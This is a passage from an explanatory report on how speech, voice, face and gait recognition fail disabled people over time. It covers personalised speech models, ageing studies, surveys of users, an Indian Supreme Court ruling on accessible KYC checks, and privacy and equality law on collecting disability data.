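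The study does not show whether the corrections keep the model up to date. The fairy-tale test used the first 1.1 hours the speaker recorded, so it measured how well later recordings help with earlier speech. Someone whose speech is declining needs earlier recordings to help with later speech.

*DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities* (Condado and Lobo, 2026) describes a system built by its user, Paulo Condado, a Portuguese researcher who has had cerebral palsy from birth. He recorded 765 sentences, lasting 3 hours and 22 minutes, over a few weeks in late summer 2026. Fernando Lobo wrote 100 test sentences without seeing Condado's, and Condado recorded them on a different day so that shared tiredness or room conditions would not make the error rate look lower. Fine-tuning on an ordinary desktop computer cut Whisper's word error rate from 30.4 to 12.4 per cent.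 Condado's app repeats what he said in a synthetic voice after about 1.9 seconds, though it works noticeably worse in noisy places. He plans to save what he says to the app, correct the transcripts from time to time and retrain the model on them, but has not done this yet.

Both projects had expert help or an expert user. *How People Living With Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis Use Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition* (Cave, 2024) follows three people with ALS, called Pam, Bob and Elsbeth in the paper, who used Project Relate, a Google app that anyone with an Android phone can train on their own speech. Cave, a speech therapist, filmed each of them talking with a friend or partner over a period of up to a year.

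Relate requires at least 500 recorded phrases. Pam recorded 3,707, often with her husband's help, and found out only afterwards that more than a hundred were silent or unusable. Her word error rate in conversation ranged from 38 to 53 per cent, with no steady improvement. Elsbeth had to take breaks while recording because her voice worsened as she tired. She also found that the captions were accurate at the start of a conversation and then went wrong.

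Bob was the only one whose speech declined measurably, from intelligible about half the time to "occasional words decipherable". His error rate rose from 33.6 per cent in the first session to 42.5 per cent in the eighth, about ten months later. Most of the rise came by the third session, before the therapist's grade changed, so the decline in his speech may not explain all of it. Bob also looked at the captions more and more, possibly to see how fast his speech was deteriorating.

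Relate could not tell users when to update their models. It predicted an error rate of 15 to 35 per cent for Bob throughout, but the actual rate was above 35 per cent in seven of his eight sessions. It predicted less than 15 per cent for Elsbeth, whose actual rate was always above 30 per cent. The app bases these predictions on stock phrases, which are easier to recognise than conversation.

### Voices and faces over the years

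Researchers have followed far more people through ordinary ageing than through illness. *VoxKnesset* (Marmor, Zulti and colleagues, 2026) uses speeches by 393 members of the Israeli parliament, recorded between 2009 and 2025. The best voice check's equal error rate rose from 2.15 to 4.58 per cent when 15 years had passed since the first sample. This is the error rate when a system is set to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person.

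Marmor and colleagues also trained software to estimate age from voices, using speakers of many different ages, and tested it on recordings of the same person made years apart. The software estimated that the person had aged only one or two years, however much time had passed. Software trained on pairs of recordings of the same person did much better, estimating 8.5 to 10 years when the true gap was 14. The first version had learned how older people differ from younger people, not how one person changes. A developer who fills every age band with different people may therefore teach a system very little about ageing. The training data needs to include the same people at different ages.

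*VoxAging* (Ai, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared voices and faces using weekly videos of 293 people, some spanning as long as 17 years. Among the English speakers, the equal error rate rose over ten years from 2.89 to 3.87 per cent for the best voice check and from 0.31 to 1.52 per cent for a face recognition system. The face system's rate grew about fivefold but was still less than half the voice check's. In a separate comparison, the voice check's rate rose from 3.54 to 4.09 per cent for men and from 4.15 to 6.77 per cent for women.

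Neither dataset records anyone's health, and both probably lose people when they become ill. A politician whose stroke ends her career gives no more speeches, and someone with advancing ALS may stop posting videos. The results for long gaps therefore describe people who could still speak in public. This may be why the error rate for people over 60, the oldest group in Ai and colleagues' study, rose only from 2.82 to 3.12 per cent, though that group had only ten people.

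Faces change slowly in healthy adults. For *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) repeatedly photographed volunteers at a German university for more than two and a half years. The 492 people enrolled were about 31 years old on average, and the paper includes no information about illness or injury. One commercial system's similarity scores, which run from 0 to 1, were on average 0.0155 lower in the third year than at the start. This drop was only about a fifteenth of the distance between the starting average and the 0.755 threshold, and the system rejected nobody. Scores varied more from day to day than they changed over the whole period.

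Camera angle mattered much more. The system failed to recognise 7.3 per cent of pictures taken from 45 degrees above the face and 17.1 per cent of those taken from 45 degrees below. At 15 degrees it almost never failed. Someone who starts using a wheelchair, or whose neck muscles weaken, may face the camera at a new angle from one week to the next. Few door cameras would be 45 degrees off, but a smaller change could still affect the score more than years of ageing.

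Ageing does cause failures over longer periods. NIST (2021) reports that algorithms miss more matches as the time between two photographs grows. Biometric Update's *MSU researchers investigate how aging can affect facial recognition systems* describes a Michigan State University study that found accuracy could fall once photographs were more than six years apart. Pete Langenfeld of the Michigan State Police said the study showed the importance of taking new pictures every four to five years. Biometric Update adds that some people's faces age faster than others', partly because of their health, so a single interval for everybody would work least well for people with some illnesses.

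### Walks after a few months

Tests of gait recognition over time cover months instead of years, and their results differ. Veres, Nixon and Carter (2005), in *Modelling the time-variant covariates for gait recognition*, found that recognition rates fell significantly after six months. Matovski and Nixon later controlled what people wore, in *The effect of time on gait recognition performance*, and identified 95 per cent of walks correctly over nine months. They found that clothing affected accuracy much more than time did, so clothes may account for some of the earlier fall. Another common test of recognition over time, described in *Automatic learning of gait signatures for people identification* (2016), has only 16 people in its test set.

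None of these tests seems to have followed anyone through an illness or injury, although engineers know that both matter. Isaac, Elias and colleagues (2019) explain in *Trait of Gait* that an injured person walks in a way that avoids pain, and that the walk changes in proportion to the injury. Tiredness makes a walk less stable and more variable.

Malmir (2018), in *Exploratory studies of human gait changes using depth cameras and sample entropy*, had ten healthy students walk normally and then with a knee brace, an ankle brace, a cane or a walker. Software identified which of the five conditions applied 98.7 per cent of the time. A walking aid therefore changes the same person's gait pattern a great deal. Malmir did not test whether software could still recognise each student when they used the cane.

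### Keeping a system up to date

The simplest remedy is to re-enrol people at regular intervals. Intervals of four or five years may suit a healthy face, but Speaker 1 went from mild to profound impairment in less than 11 months. People whose impairments change quickly need a system that responds to the change, and the bank could monitor their scores to detect it. Suppose a customer's similarity score starts at 0.85 and falls by 0.03 a month because of ALS. She would reach the threshold of 0.70 after five months. If she called once a month and the bank replaced her stored sample after every accepted call, each new call would score about 0.82 and the system would keep accepting her.

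Automatic updating would not have helped the customer who had a stroke. Her score fell from 0.85 to 0.58 from one call to the next, so the bank had no accepted call from which to learn her new voice. Automatic updating is also risky, because if an impostor gets through once, the impostor's data becomes part of the stored sample. Liberman and colleagues tested headphones that added new walking patterns automatically, and the headphones let some impostors through.

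Training a speech recogniser further on a small set of recordings can make it lose abilities it had before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Learning to Hear Hesitation* (2026) points out that developers would have to repeat the training whenever new recordings arrived, which is very inefficient. Some methods let a model learn continually without forgetting, but the paper reports that nobody had yet applied them to stuttered or impaired speech. *Rethinking Continual Learning for Speech and Audio* (2026) warns that adapting a model for one task, such as recognising emotion, may damage features that another task needs, such as those that identify the speaker.

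A shared model is a useful fallback because it requires nothing from the person. One did slightly better than Speaker 2's outdated personal model, and shared models have improved since then. But they still get about a third of words wrong for people with severe impairments. Pam, Bob and Elsbeth all wrote or typed when it was important for others to understand exactly what they meant.

Whichever method a developer chooses, somebody has to provide the new data. The recordings that helped Speakers 1 and 2 most came from the stage of the disease when speaking was hardest. An app that learns from daily use spreads the effort over time, but its user still has to notice and correct the mistakes, which requires good eyesight and some control of the hands. Relatives often do part of this work, as Pam's husband did, but people who live alone may have nobody to help.

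A voice check has no equivalent of a shared model, because it needs a sample from the particular customer. If her voice changes suddenly, the old sample can't confirm her identity, so she needs another way to prove who she is, such as a passcode, before the bank can accept the new voice.

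## Reports from use: surveys, complaints and court cases

Most laboratory tests begin with a usable picture or recording. In daily life, many disabled people cannot provide one because the camera is too high, the time limit is too short, or the software asks for a movement they cannot make. People describe these failures in surveys, complaints and court cases. But those who report a failure are not a random sample, and their reports seldom show how often the same system fails everybody else.

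### Forty people and the sensors around them

For *Sense and Accessibility* (2020), Kane, Guo and Morris surveyed 40 American adults with physical impairments in the summer of 2019. Participants were found by a recruiting service and spent about 46 minutes each on an online questionnaire. The researchers described 22 situations, asked participants whether each had happened to them, and invited them to explain how. Twenty-eight of the 40 used a power wheelchair and 16 a manual one. Only one had a facial difference and four had trouble making themselves understood, so the results are mainly about wheelchair users.

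The table converts the survey's percentages into numbers of people. The last column is a judgement about what would help, based on the incidents people described.

| Experience | People, out of 40 | Example | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could not move quickly enough | 29 | Lift doors closed on a wheelchair user | A longer time limit |
| Could not reach a button or sensor | 25 | A door button was in a tight corner | A better position |
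| System did not notice them | 22 | A hospital's door sensor was too high | A better position, sometimes more training data |
| System took them for someone else or did not recognise them | 15 | A fingerprint reader could not read bent fingers | Sometimes more training data, often another method |
| System got their age, gender, height or weight wrong | 3 | Software took a man on a ventilator for a woman | More training data |

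Training data is irrelevant to the two most common problems, at least for now. A lift door usually closes after a fixed time. But Kane and colleagues point out that designers can increasingly replace fixed settings with models based on how people have used a device. If a door learned its closing time from the average passenger, slow passengers could become outliers in that system too.

The third problem is harder to classify because neither the participants nor the researchers could tell which kind of system had failed to detect them. Many automatic doors and lights use a simple motion or distance sensor that does not learn from data, and several people solved the problem by raising their seat or waving. Training data would matter for a door that uses a camera to look for bodies. In the WheelPose experiment, adding pictures of wheelchair users to the training data roughly doubled one detector's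 score.

More varied recordings would probably help some of the people in the fourth group. One man's ventilator changed his voice, and he had trouble with automated phone services such as his bank's. Another participant, who has cerebral palsy, said speech recognition printed the wrong words. In experiments, adding speakers to the training data has reduced this fault. But a woman whose joints are fixed in a bent position could not flatten her fingers on a fingerprint reader, and another participant's fingers were often too cold for it. Another woman said the face check on her computer would recognise her cat but not her. It usually recognised her if she got out of her wheelchair and sat on the floor, which suggests the camera's angle was at fault.

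Some people also have trouble holding still. One participant's phone often stayed locked because he could not place his finger the same way each time, and Mankoff and colleagues note that designers often overlook people who cannot keep still enough for a biometric reading. Training on more pictures of people who move might help software cope with some blur, but it would not help someone whose hand does not reach the reader.

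A failure rate for face, voice or fingerprint systems can't be calculated from the answers of the 15 people in the fourth row. The researchers' examples for that question included a motion sensor that fails to notice somebody, so some of the 15 may have meant a light switch. Even in a random sample, 15 out of 40 would be compatible with a true share of about 24 to 53 per cent. There was also no comparison group, and nearly everyone has had a motion-sensor light go off while they were in the room.

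The survey probably understated the problem in other ways too. It excluded people who rely on screen readers because its software did not work reliably with screen readers. All participants could manage an hour-long online form, and 26 of the 40 rated their knowledge of computers above average. People also cannot report failures they never notice, such as a camera matching them to a stranger. Reports from use therefore contain many false rejections and very few false matches, the error that seemed most common among people with Down syndrome.

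Twenty-five of the 40 people avoided technologies that they knew or suspected would not work for them. Several had never bought a fitness tracker because they use a wheelchair, although Apple had already adapted its watch for wheelchair users. Better training data will not help people who do not know that a product has improved. When people give up on a fingerprint reader, they also stop producing errors, so its records look better.

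### The friend who travels backwards

The AI Now report based its broadest claim, that no amount of additional data can solve the problem, on Jutta Treviranus's story about driving software and a friend who moves backwards in a wheelchair. In *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, Treviranus (2017) writes that the friend, Adam, has cerebral palsy and propels himself with his feet, faster than most people walk, looking over his shoulder and not always in a straight line. At road crossings, well-meaning strangers may grab the chair, turn it round and push him back onto the pavement.

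Treviranus predicted that machines would understand him no better, because developers remove unusual data as noise. The article contains no test of driving software, but it announces a competition in which developers would face secret tests built from unusual cases. Kane and colleagues cite her 2018 essay, *Sidewalk Toronto and Why Smarter is Not Better*, for reports of self-driving systems that had trouble with people with physical differences. She probably first described the test herself in that essay.

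The story changes as others retell it. The friend is a man in the 2017 article and a woman in later versions. According to *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in AVs*, a brief from the American disability rights organisation DREDF, the system did not recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the car should proceed through the junction. 1cademy's *Disability as an AI Outlier* (2023), an entry in a study wiki, includes the ending in which later models ran the friend over with "greater confidence". It also states as fact what Treviranus had only presumed, that the models assumed wheelchairs always move forwards.

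The two versions describe different faults. If the software did not detect a person, more pictures of wheelchair users would probably help. If it detected a wheelchair user but misjudged the direction, more pictures of people rolling forwards could make the fault worse. Suppose Adam is crossing a road backwards at 1.5 metres a second. After two seconds he will be three metres further across, but software that assumes he moves the way he faces will place him three metres back, an error of six metres. It might then predict that he is leaving the car's path.

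That mechanism is plausible, but the only evidence for it is one anecdote. The accounts do not name the models, give the number of trials or show how confidence was measured. General improvements to the software can also raise its confidence, so a higher score may not come from the added wheelchair data. A proper test would run the same footage through versions of one model whose training data differed only in how many wheelchair users it included and how many of those users travelled backwards.

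Repetition can make a single report look like several. In August 2025, DREDF (2025) mentioned "modeling and anecdotes" of self-driving cars speeding up when they meet a wheelchair user. Just before that, the remarks refer to DREDF's own 2022 brief, so Treviranus's test may be one of the cases it meant.

### Faces that gates, banks and employers' apps refuse

The campaigning alliance Face Equality International surveyed 60 people in late 2024 for its report *Facial recognition and the facial difference community*. Most lived in Britain or the United States, and their conditions included burns, birthmarks, paralysis and the effects of cancer surgery. Seventy-seven per cent said their condition made their face look asymmetric, and 58 per cent said it affected how their face moved. The table shows, in percentages, how often people who had tried each technology said it worked for them.

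| Technology | Never | Occasionally | Sometimes | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | 12 | 23 | 23 | 27 |
| Bank and similar secure apps | 14 | 4 | 29 | 21 |
| Unlocking a phone | 8 | 14 | not given | 19 |
| Sorting personal photographs | 4 | 11 | 43 | 25 |

These percentages would fit groups of about 26 to 37 people for each technology. If so, the 14 per cent for whom bank apps never worked were four people.

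The survey also had no comparison group, which affects some columns more than others. If an e-gate wrongly refused any traveller 5 per cent of the time, only about 36 per cent of travellers would get through every time over 20 trips, so a figure of 27 per cent need not mean that the gates work much worse for people with facial differences. The "never" column is harder to explain by occasional errors, because a gate that usually works should not keep refusing the same person, although some of those people may have tried only once or twice.

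People's written accounts show the consequences more clearly than the percentages do. A bank locked one person out of an account, and its staff had to contact head office to turn off face recognition. Another could not make transfers because their bank's app would not complete its face set-up. A third had a job offer that depended on a background check, but the identity apps would not accept their face as real. A fourth gave up trying to register with an online health service when the software could not match their face to their identity document and no staff were available to help.

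More varied faces in the training data might have prevented some of these refusals. A new phone kept prompting one person with a small, receding jaw to raise their chin, presumably because it had been trained on other jaw shapes. Other people described changes over time, as in the studies of ageing and illness. One person's phone recognises them only some of the time because their condition comes and goes. Another tries to travel while their passport is new, because their face changes so much that an older photograph might no longer match.

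A facial difference does not always make recognition harder. One person's photo app sorted pictures of them more accurately than pictures of other people, probably because of a birthmark, while another person's app sorted pictures of them as if they showed about five different people. Some people who rated their difference as barely noticeable also had trouble. A severity label would therefore have been a poor way to identify who needed help, although the ratings were self-reported and unchecked.

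Face Equality International noticed that bad experiences seemed more common among people whose faces move differently. The charity suspects that the cause is liveness checks, which require a person to blink, nod or turn to prove that the camera is filming a live face, not a photograph or mask. It says the sample is too small to be sure and that some failures may have been ordinary technical faults. It does not claim that the 60 respondents are representative. It advertised the survey through its own social media and its members, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to answer.

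Facial age checks may create similar problems. The newsletter article *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read* argues that nobody has rigorously measured how badly age estimation fails for disabled people. The audit of people with Down syndrome, in which one program mistook many adults for minors, partly addresses this. But nobody seems to have counted the disabled adults whom websites have turned away.

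### The woman who could not blink

In July 2023 Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to a branch of ICICI Bank in India to open an account. She could not complete the digital identity check because staff insisted that she blink, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. KYC stands for "know your customer", the checks that banks, phone companies and others make before accepting a customer.

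The Supreme Court of India heard a petition from Prasun and other survivors together with one from Amar Jain. According to LawFoyer's *Pragya Prasun & Ors. v. Union of India & Ors*, the petitioners were acid-attack survivors with permanent damage to their faces and eyes, and one person who was completely blind. They challenged rules made under India's money-laundering law and by its central bank, which required live photographs and liveness checks without an accessible alternative.

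Justices J. B. Pardiwala and R. Mahadevan ruled for them on 30 April 2025 and gave 20 directions to the government and the central bank, as The Week's *'Digital access intrinsic component' SC directs inclusive KYC process for disabled* (2025) reported. The judges held that closing the digital divide was a constitutional duty and no longer just a policy choice.

The court told the authorities to let people in the petitioners' position complete the check in another, accessible way. Verdictum's *Supreme Court Issues Directions For Making Process Of Digital KYC Accessible* also lists sign language interpretation, captions, audio descriptions, Braille and easy-to-read formats. JurisHour's *Supreme Court Directs Inclusive Digital KYC For Acid Attack Survivors* adds that institutions must display notices about the alternative methods, their staff must have disability training, and the central bank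 must monitor compliance.

These measures change the procedure around the software, which is appropriate because the bank refused Prasun over a movement, before the question of whether her face matched a photograph arose. A check that requires a blink would still refuse someone who cannot close her eyes, even if a developer added thousands of scarred faces to the training data under any number of categories. More varied faces would matter if the bank switched to software that judges whether a face is live without requiring a movement, since such software might mistake severe scars for a mask if its training data included none.

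Changing the required movement would only change who fails. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil liberties group, told the White House that some blind people cannot nod at a camera or make eye contact with it without help (CDT, 2022). Someone with a stiff neck might be able to blink but not nod. Someone who can do neither might be able to read out a number, but requiring that would exclude people who cannot speak.

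A court case is better evidence than an anonymous survey that a particular refusal happened and that it resulted from a rule, but it does not show how often such refusals happen. Prasun's case took 21 months from the bank branch to the judgment and needed several lawyers. Most people who cannot open an account presumably ask a relative for help or do without instead. The order also does not show how many branches now offer the alternative, which depends on staff knowing about it and on the central bank's checks.

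### Another way in, and what it costs

With an alternative to biometric checks, nobody needs to know why the software failed, an advantage that no dataset can match. A bank that lets any customer use a passcode, visit a branch or speak to staff serves the woman whose stroke changed her voice, the man on a ventilator and the person with a heavy cold without needing a category for any of them.

But no single alternative suits everyone. One woman in the survey by Kane and colleagues has other people type her passwords because she has trouble with touchscreens. Mankoff and colleagues note that face recognition may be easier than a passcode for someone with limited use of their hands, so banning biometrics would shut out some of the people the ban was meant to protect. One person with a facial difference had given up on face checks, could not use fingerprint readers either, and dreaded the day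 banks would accept nothing else.

Delay is the most obvious problem. When a passport gate fails, the traveller has to find an officer, and one person told Face Equality International that officers usually comment on their face. Another said the wait was longest at quiet times, when fewer officers are on duty because the gates are supposed to do the work. Even where a manual check is available, it can therefore be slow and humiliating if it isn't properly staffed.

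The staff time need not be large. If a bank handles 10,000 voice checks a month and sends 2 per cent of callers to a person for ten minutes each, the calls take about 33 hours a month, roughly a fifth of one full-time job. Organisations that introduced biometrics to close branches and call centres may still resist paying for this, and a service that operates entirely through an app may have nobody to take the calls.

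Failed checks sometimes harm home care workers, who have even less power to refuse them. Many American home care programmes require the care worker or the client to confirm each visit within a set time by a voice or face check. CDT explains that clients who cannot speak clearly or hold still may be unable to do this, and the worker then has to use a website that can be difficult to navigate. The worker loses pay if the visit stays unconfirmed, so a disabled person who cannot complete the check may find it harder to keep a carer.

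Security is a more serious objection, because an impostor will choose whichever route is easiest to get through. Suppose the bank's voice check admits one impostor in 1,000, while staff who ask for a date of birth and a recent payment admit one in 50. The account is then only as safe as the staff's questions. The bank could call back on a registered number or ask to see documents at a branch, but a branch visit is hard for someone who rarely leaves home.

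The lack of a proper alternative also weakens security, because people make their own arrangements. Participants told Kane and colleagues that they gave helpers their passwords, waited for somebody they trusted to log them in, or had another person hold a phone up to their face. One man could not reach the screen at a supermarket checkout, so someone else signed for him. An official alternative, with staff who check who is calling and keep a record, may be safer than a password shared with several carers.

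Mankoff and colleagues worry that a separate system for disabled people will fall behind as developers update the main one. They prefer a single system flexible enough to adapt, much as a phone can offer everyone a face check, a fingerprint reader and a passcode on the same screen. The bank could likewise offer every caller the choice at the start. If it reserved the staff route for people who could prove they had an impairment, it would need the labels that the route was meant to avoid.

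A staffed route would also let the bank count how many genuine customers the software refuses, and how often it refuses the same ones, which the bank cannot learn from the voice check alone. It could do this once staff had confirmed who the rejected callers were, without asking anyone for a diagnosis. The count would be too low, because some customers would hang up before they reached a person.

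## Privacy, law and the case against collecting more disability data

A bank that lets any caller speak to staff doesn't need to know who has had a stroke. Adding people to the training data, however, means recording those with unusual voices, faces or walks, and adding labels puts their impairments on record. Some disability scholars argue that collecting this information can harm the people it is meant to help. This concern became more pressing in July 2026, when the European Union gave companies wider permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias.

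### Labels that identify people

Suppose a speech dataset contains no names but gives each speaker's condition, age band, sex, accent and home region. In one region of half a million people, 25 have ALS. Five of them are over 75, three of those are women, and one of the three has a Spanish accent. An employer or insurer who knows these details about her can find her entry in the dataset, read her severity grade and listen to her recordings.

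To check whether software works for older speakers with a particular accent, a developer needs labels that can also identify those speakers. Philippa Duell-Piening, a disability human rights scholar, discusses this risk in *The Limits of Representation* (2026), an article on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog. A few linked characteristics, such as migration background, sexual orientation and disability, may identify a person even after their name and address are removed.

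Recordings are even harder to anonymise, because people who know the speaker may recognise the voice. The Speech Accessibility Project publishes details such as age and region only as totals. This policy would protect the woman with ALS, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether their software fails people like her.

### What others could do with the information

Mankoff and colleagues warn that disabled people can lose insurance, medical care or work if they disclose their disability, but do not estimate how often this happens. They also point out that a system able to detect a disability can track its progress, and may reveal a condition before the person has a diagnosis or give the wrong diagnosis. The bank would face this problem if it monitored changes in customers' scores, because a score that falls by 0.03 a month could reveal an illness the customer has not mentioned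 to anyone.

Software can also sort people by disability on purpose. HireVue, an American company that sells software for video job interviews, has a patent on file for detecting disability. Mankoff and colleagues accept that the company aimed to reduce discrimination, but warn that others could use such detection without people's consent to deny them jobs, housing or education. American law forbids employers to ask applicants about disability, but a detector could reveal it without a question being asked. Mankoff and colleagues add that the same law protects anyone whom others treat as disabled, even without a diagnosis, and that no biometric system can detect how other people treat someone. They therefore oppose using biometrics to decide who qualifies for services.

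Researchers have detected Parkinson's from how people walk and how they move a computer mouse. A dataset of unusual walks, collected so that cameras recognise people with Parkinson's correctly, could also be used to train cameras to flag them as having the disease. Detection from speech seems less advanced, since the study of sound profiles described earlier identified individual speakers' conditions little better than guessing.

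European law only partly restricts this use. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that infer someone's race, religion, political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation from biometric data. Disability is not on that list. The Act's definition of a biometric categorisation system, included in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers software that assigns people to categories using their biometric data. Such software may sort people by disability, but the Act treats it as high-risk and imposes extra duties.

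### Recognising the impairment instead of the person

If software recognised a rare impairment instead of the person, as Mankoff and colleagues fear, it would also put at risk the accounts of people who share that impairment. Suppose the bank's voice check wrongly accepts one stranger in 1,000, but one in 50 among people whose speech is slurred in the same way as the customer's. If everyone in her stroke support group of 50 had the same slurring, about one other member could get into her account.

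The evidence for this danger is mixed. Face recognition software mistook people with Down syndrome for one another, but people with Parkinson's were easier to tell apart by their walk than healthy people were. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on impaired voices.

If the danger is real, it is a reason to collect more data. With only two or three slurred voices in the training data, the software can easily use slurring to tell those speakers from everyone else. With several hundred, it would have to learn how they differ from each other. The supplier would need to know which recordings came from the same person, but not anyone's diagnosis.

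### Fairness and the power to diagnose

Some critics object to fairness as the goal. Bennett and Keyes (2019), in *What is the Point of Fairness?*, discuss software that looks for signs of autism in children's faces and movements. Doctors already miss autism more often in girls and in children from ethnic minorities, and software that learns from past diagnoses may repeat their mistakes. A fairness approach would add more of these children to the training data. Bennett and Keyes think this would be better than doing nothing but would leave the main problem in place.

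Even if the software became equally accurate for every child, families would still need a formal diagnosis, controlled by professionals, to get support. A computer's result could make the professionals' judgement harder to challenge and lead others to give even less weight to what autistic people say about themselves. The software's developers also assume early diagnosis helps, but it can lead to harmful treatments intended to change a child's behaviour.

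Their other example is software that describes a blind person's surroundings or names the people nearby. Better recognition of more kinds of faces would make the software more useful, but also more effective for surveillance. Users may also come to trust it over their own judgement.

These arguments apply best to systems whose purpose is to classify or watch people. A phone that correctly transcribes a man's slurred speech gives nobody new power over him. A bank's voice check falls in between, because greater accuracy makes it easier for the bank to justify removing other ways to access an account.

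Bennett and Keyes also point out that disabled people choose whether and how to disclose their disabilities, and that some do not consider themselves disabled. Labels will therefore be inconsistent even when a developer asks everyone the same question.

### Three doubtful assumptions

Duell-Piening questions three assumptions behind the demand for more representative disability data, including the assumption that it can correct bias. Writers use "bias" to mean inaccurate or discriminatory results, stereotyped portrayals, or people's tendency to trust a computer's recommendation. Representative data mainly addresses the first of these. Even then, its usefulness is limited because disability depends on a person's surroundings as well as their body, so developers use health data as a substitute. Disability groups are also small and varied. Duell-Piening argues that if more data cannot solve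 the problem, it is hard to call collecting it necessary.

The evidence on speech contradicts the strongest version of this objection. Google's extra recordings cut errors by about a third at each level of severity tested, although they didn't cover every kind of speaker. Duell-Piening relies partly on a hypothesis by Guo and colleagues that AI may overlook disabled people as outliers. The argument about necessity is stronger for labels than for recordings. Giving speech software a speaker's diagnosis barely improved its transcripts, so a company would struggle to show that it needs diagnoses for training.

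Another assumption is that safeguards work. Duell-Piening notes that researchers have extracted personal data from trained AI models in some circumstances, and that rare information may be the easiest to expose. The risk depends on the product. A voice check that only accepts or rejects a caller reveals much less to an attacker than software that can imitate a voice.

The last assumption is that developers can gather representative data without violating human rights. A company might demand information it doesn't need from people who have no other way to get an essential service. Disclosure also has worse consequences for some people than for others, and Duell-Piening, who has studied disability data about refugees, argues that people have many good reasons to keep such information private. Developers may therefore be unable to build a complete dataset without coercion.

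The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which binds the EU and its member states, requires governments to consult disabled people and respect their freedom to make their own choices. But it also calls for disability data, and the committee that monitors it has mostly encouraged countries to collect more. Duell-Piening wants the committee to examine these practices more critically, and also mentions Wald's proposal to adapt systems to individuals instead of classifying people. Personalised speech models work this way and often do better than shared ones. They still need recordings, but the person who makes them benefits.

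### What European law now allows

Duell-Piening published these objections on 17 July 2026, ten days before Article 4a of the AI Act, the new rule on sensitive data, took effect.

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations may use health data, including data about disability, only on certain grounds, such as the person's explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, explain that data can fall under these rules if its use reveals a disability, so a recording of slurred speech may count even if nobody has labelled it "stroke".

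Article 10 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data and to look for and correct harmful bias. It originally also let those companies use sensitive data to find and correct that bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that permission to Article 4a and extended it to developers and users of other AI systems.

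The permission rests on the public interest, so a company does not need the consent of the people concerned. It must, however, meet these conditions:

- Using the data is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The company protects the data with strong security, including pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes.
- No other party receives the data or gets access to it.
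- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The company records why it needed the data.

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the data be necessary. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies recommended keeping the requirement that its use be strictly necessary, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the legislators restored this stricter test. The same regulation postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as cameras that identify people at a distance, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

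The bank's voice check isn't on the Act's high-risk list, which excludes systems that only confirm a claimed identity. Article 4a permits the bank to use its customers' health data to test whether the voice check fails people who have had strokes, but under the regulation this permission "does not create any obligation" to look for bias in such systems. The customers bear the privacy risk with no guarantee that the bank will fix the failures.

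The safeguards also have drawbacks. Companies that rely on Article 4a cannot pool their data, so each would have to find its own speakers with rare conditions. A company that has deleted its recordings would need new volunteers to check the next version of its software, and could not follow the same people over the years. Explicit consent would be a better legal basis for a shared collection.

The rest of the reform, which would change data and privacy law, is still going through the legislative process separately, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October. The member states want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, a report for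 the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The final text, still to be negotiated, will affect how far the law protects recordings that carry codes instead of names.

### Why equality law treats disability differently

Binns and Kirkham examine British law, which was closely aligned with EU law when they wrote. For most traits, equality law protects everyone in the same way, so it is generally just as unlawful to treat a man worse because of his sex as a woman. But an organisation may treat disabled people more favourably, and sometimes must, because it has a duty to make reasonable adjustments. Businesses that serve the public must also plan ahead, so a bank should not wait for a customer with slurred speech to complain.

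British law also recognises "discrimination arising from disability", which has no requirement to compare the customer with somebody else and applies only to disability. An organisation discriminates in this way if it treats someone unfavourably because of something that results from their disability, such as slurred speech, and cannot justify doing so. The customer would therefore not have to prove that the bank treated her worse than another person.

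This makes some fairness methods easier to defend for disability than for race or sex. A bank that lowered its threshold to 0.55 for customers with slurred speech would be treating them more favourably, which equality law allows.

Data protection law makes the same step difficult. An organisation can use disability data to test a system on several legal grounds, but the rules are much tighter when it uses the data to help decide a person's case. If a computer alone makes a decision with significant effects, the organisation needs explicit consent or one of a few public-interest grounds. The British ground for monitoring equality does not cover decisions about individuals.

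To illustrate the conflict, Binns and Kirkham give the example of an employer that uses software to score video interviews. If the software ignores an applicant's speech impairment, it may discriminate. If it takes the impairment into account, the employer may break data protection law, because a job applicant is hardly free to refuse consent. In some cases there may be no lawful way to use the system. Binns and Kirkham think this could be good if it keeps harmful systems out of use, but a loss where a carefully adjusted system would have helped disabled people.

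The bank can offer an alternative that the employer may not have. If every customer can also reach staff, nobody has to agree to the lower threshold to use their account, so consent is more likely to be free. This makes it easier to use the data lawfully and lets people avoid sharing it. But equality law may not always require a staffed alternative. According to Binns and Kirkham, an organisation whose service is itself an AI system probably does not have to offer one.

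### Failures that nobody can prove

The best argument for collecting some disability data is that without it nobody can show that a system fails disabled people. A court can find indirect discrimination from statistics that compare groups, without knowing why a system disadvantages one of them, but compiling those statistics requires knowing who belongs to which group. Binns and Kirkham observe that little data exists on whether most practices disadvantage disabled people, which makes the practices harder to challenge. In Britain, individuals usually have to bring the case themselves, and if they lose a claim against a business, they may have to pay its legal costs.

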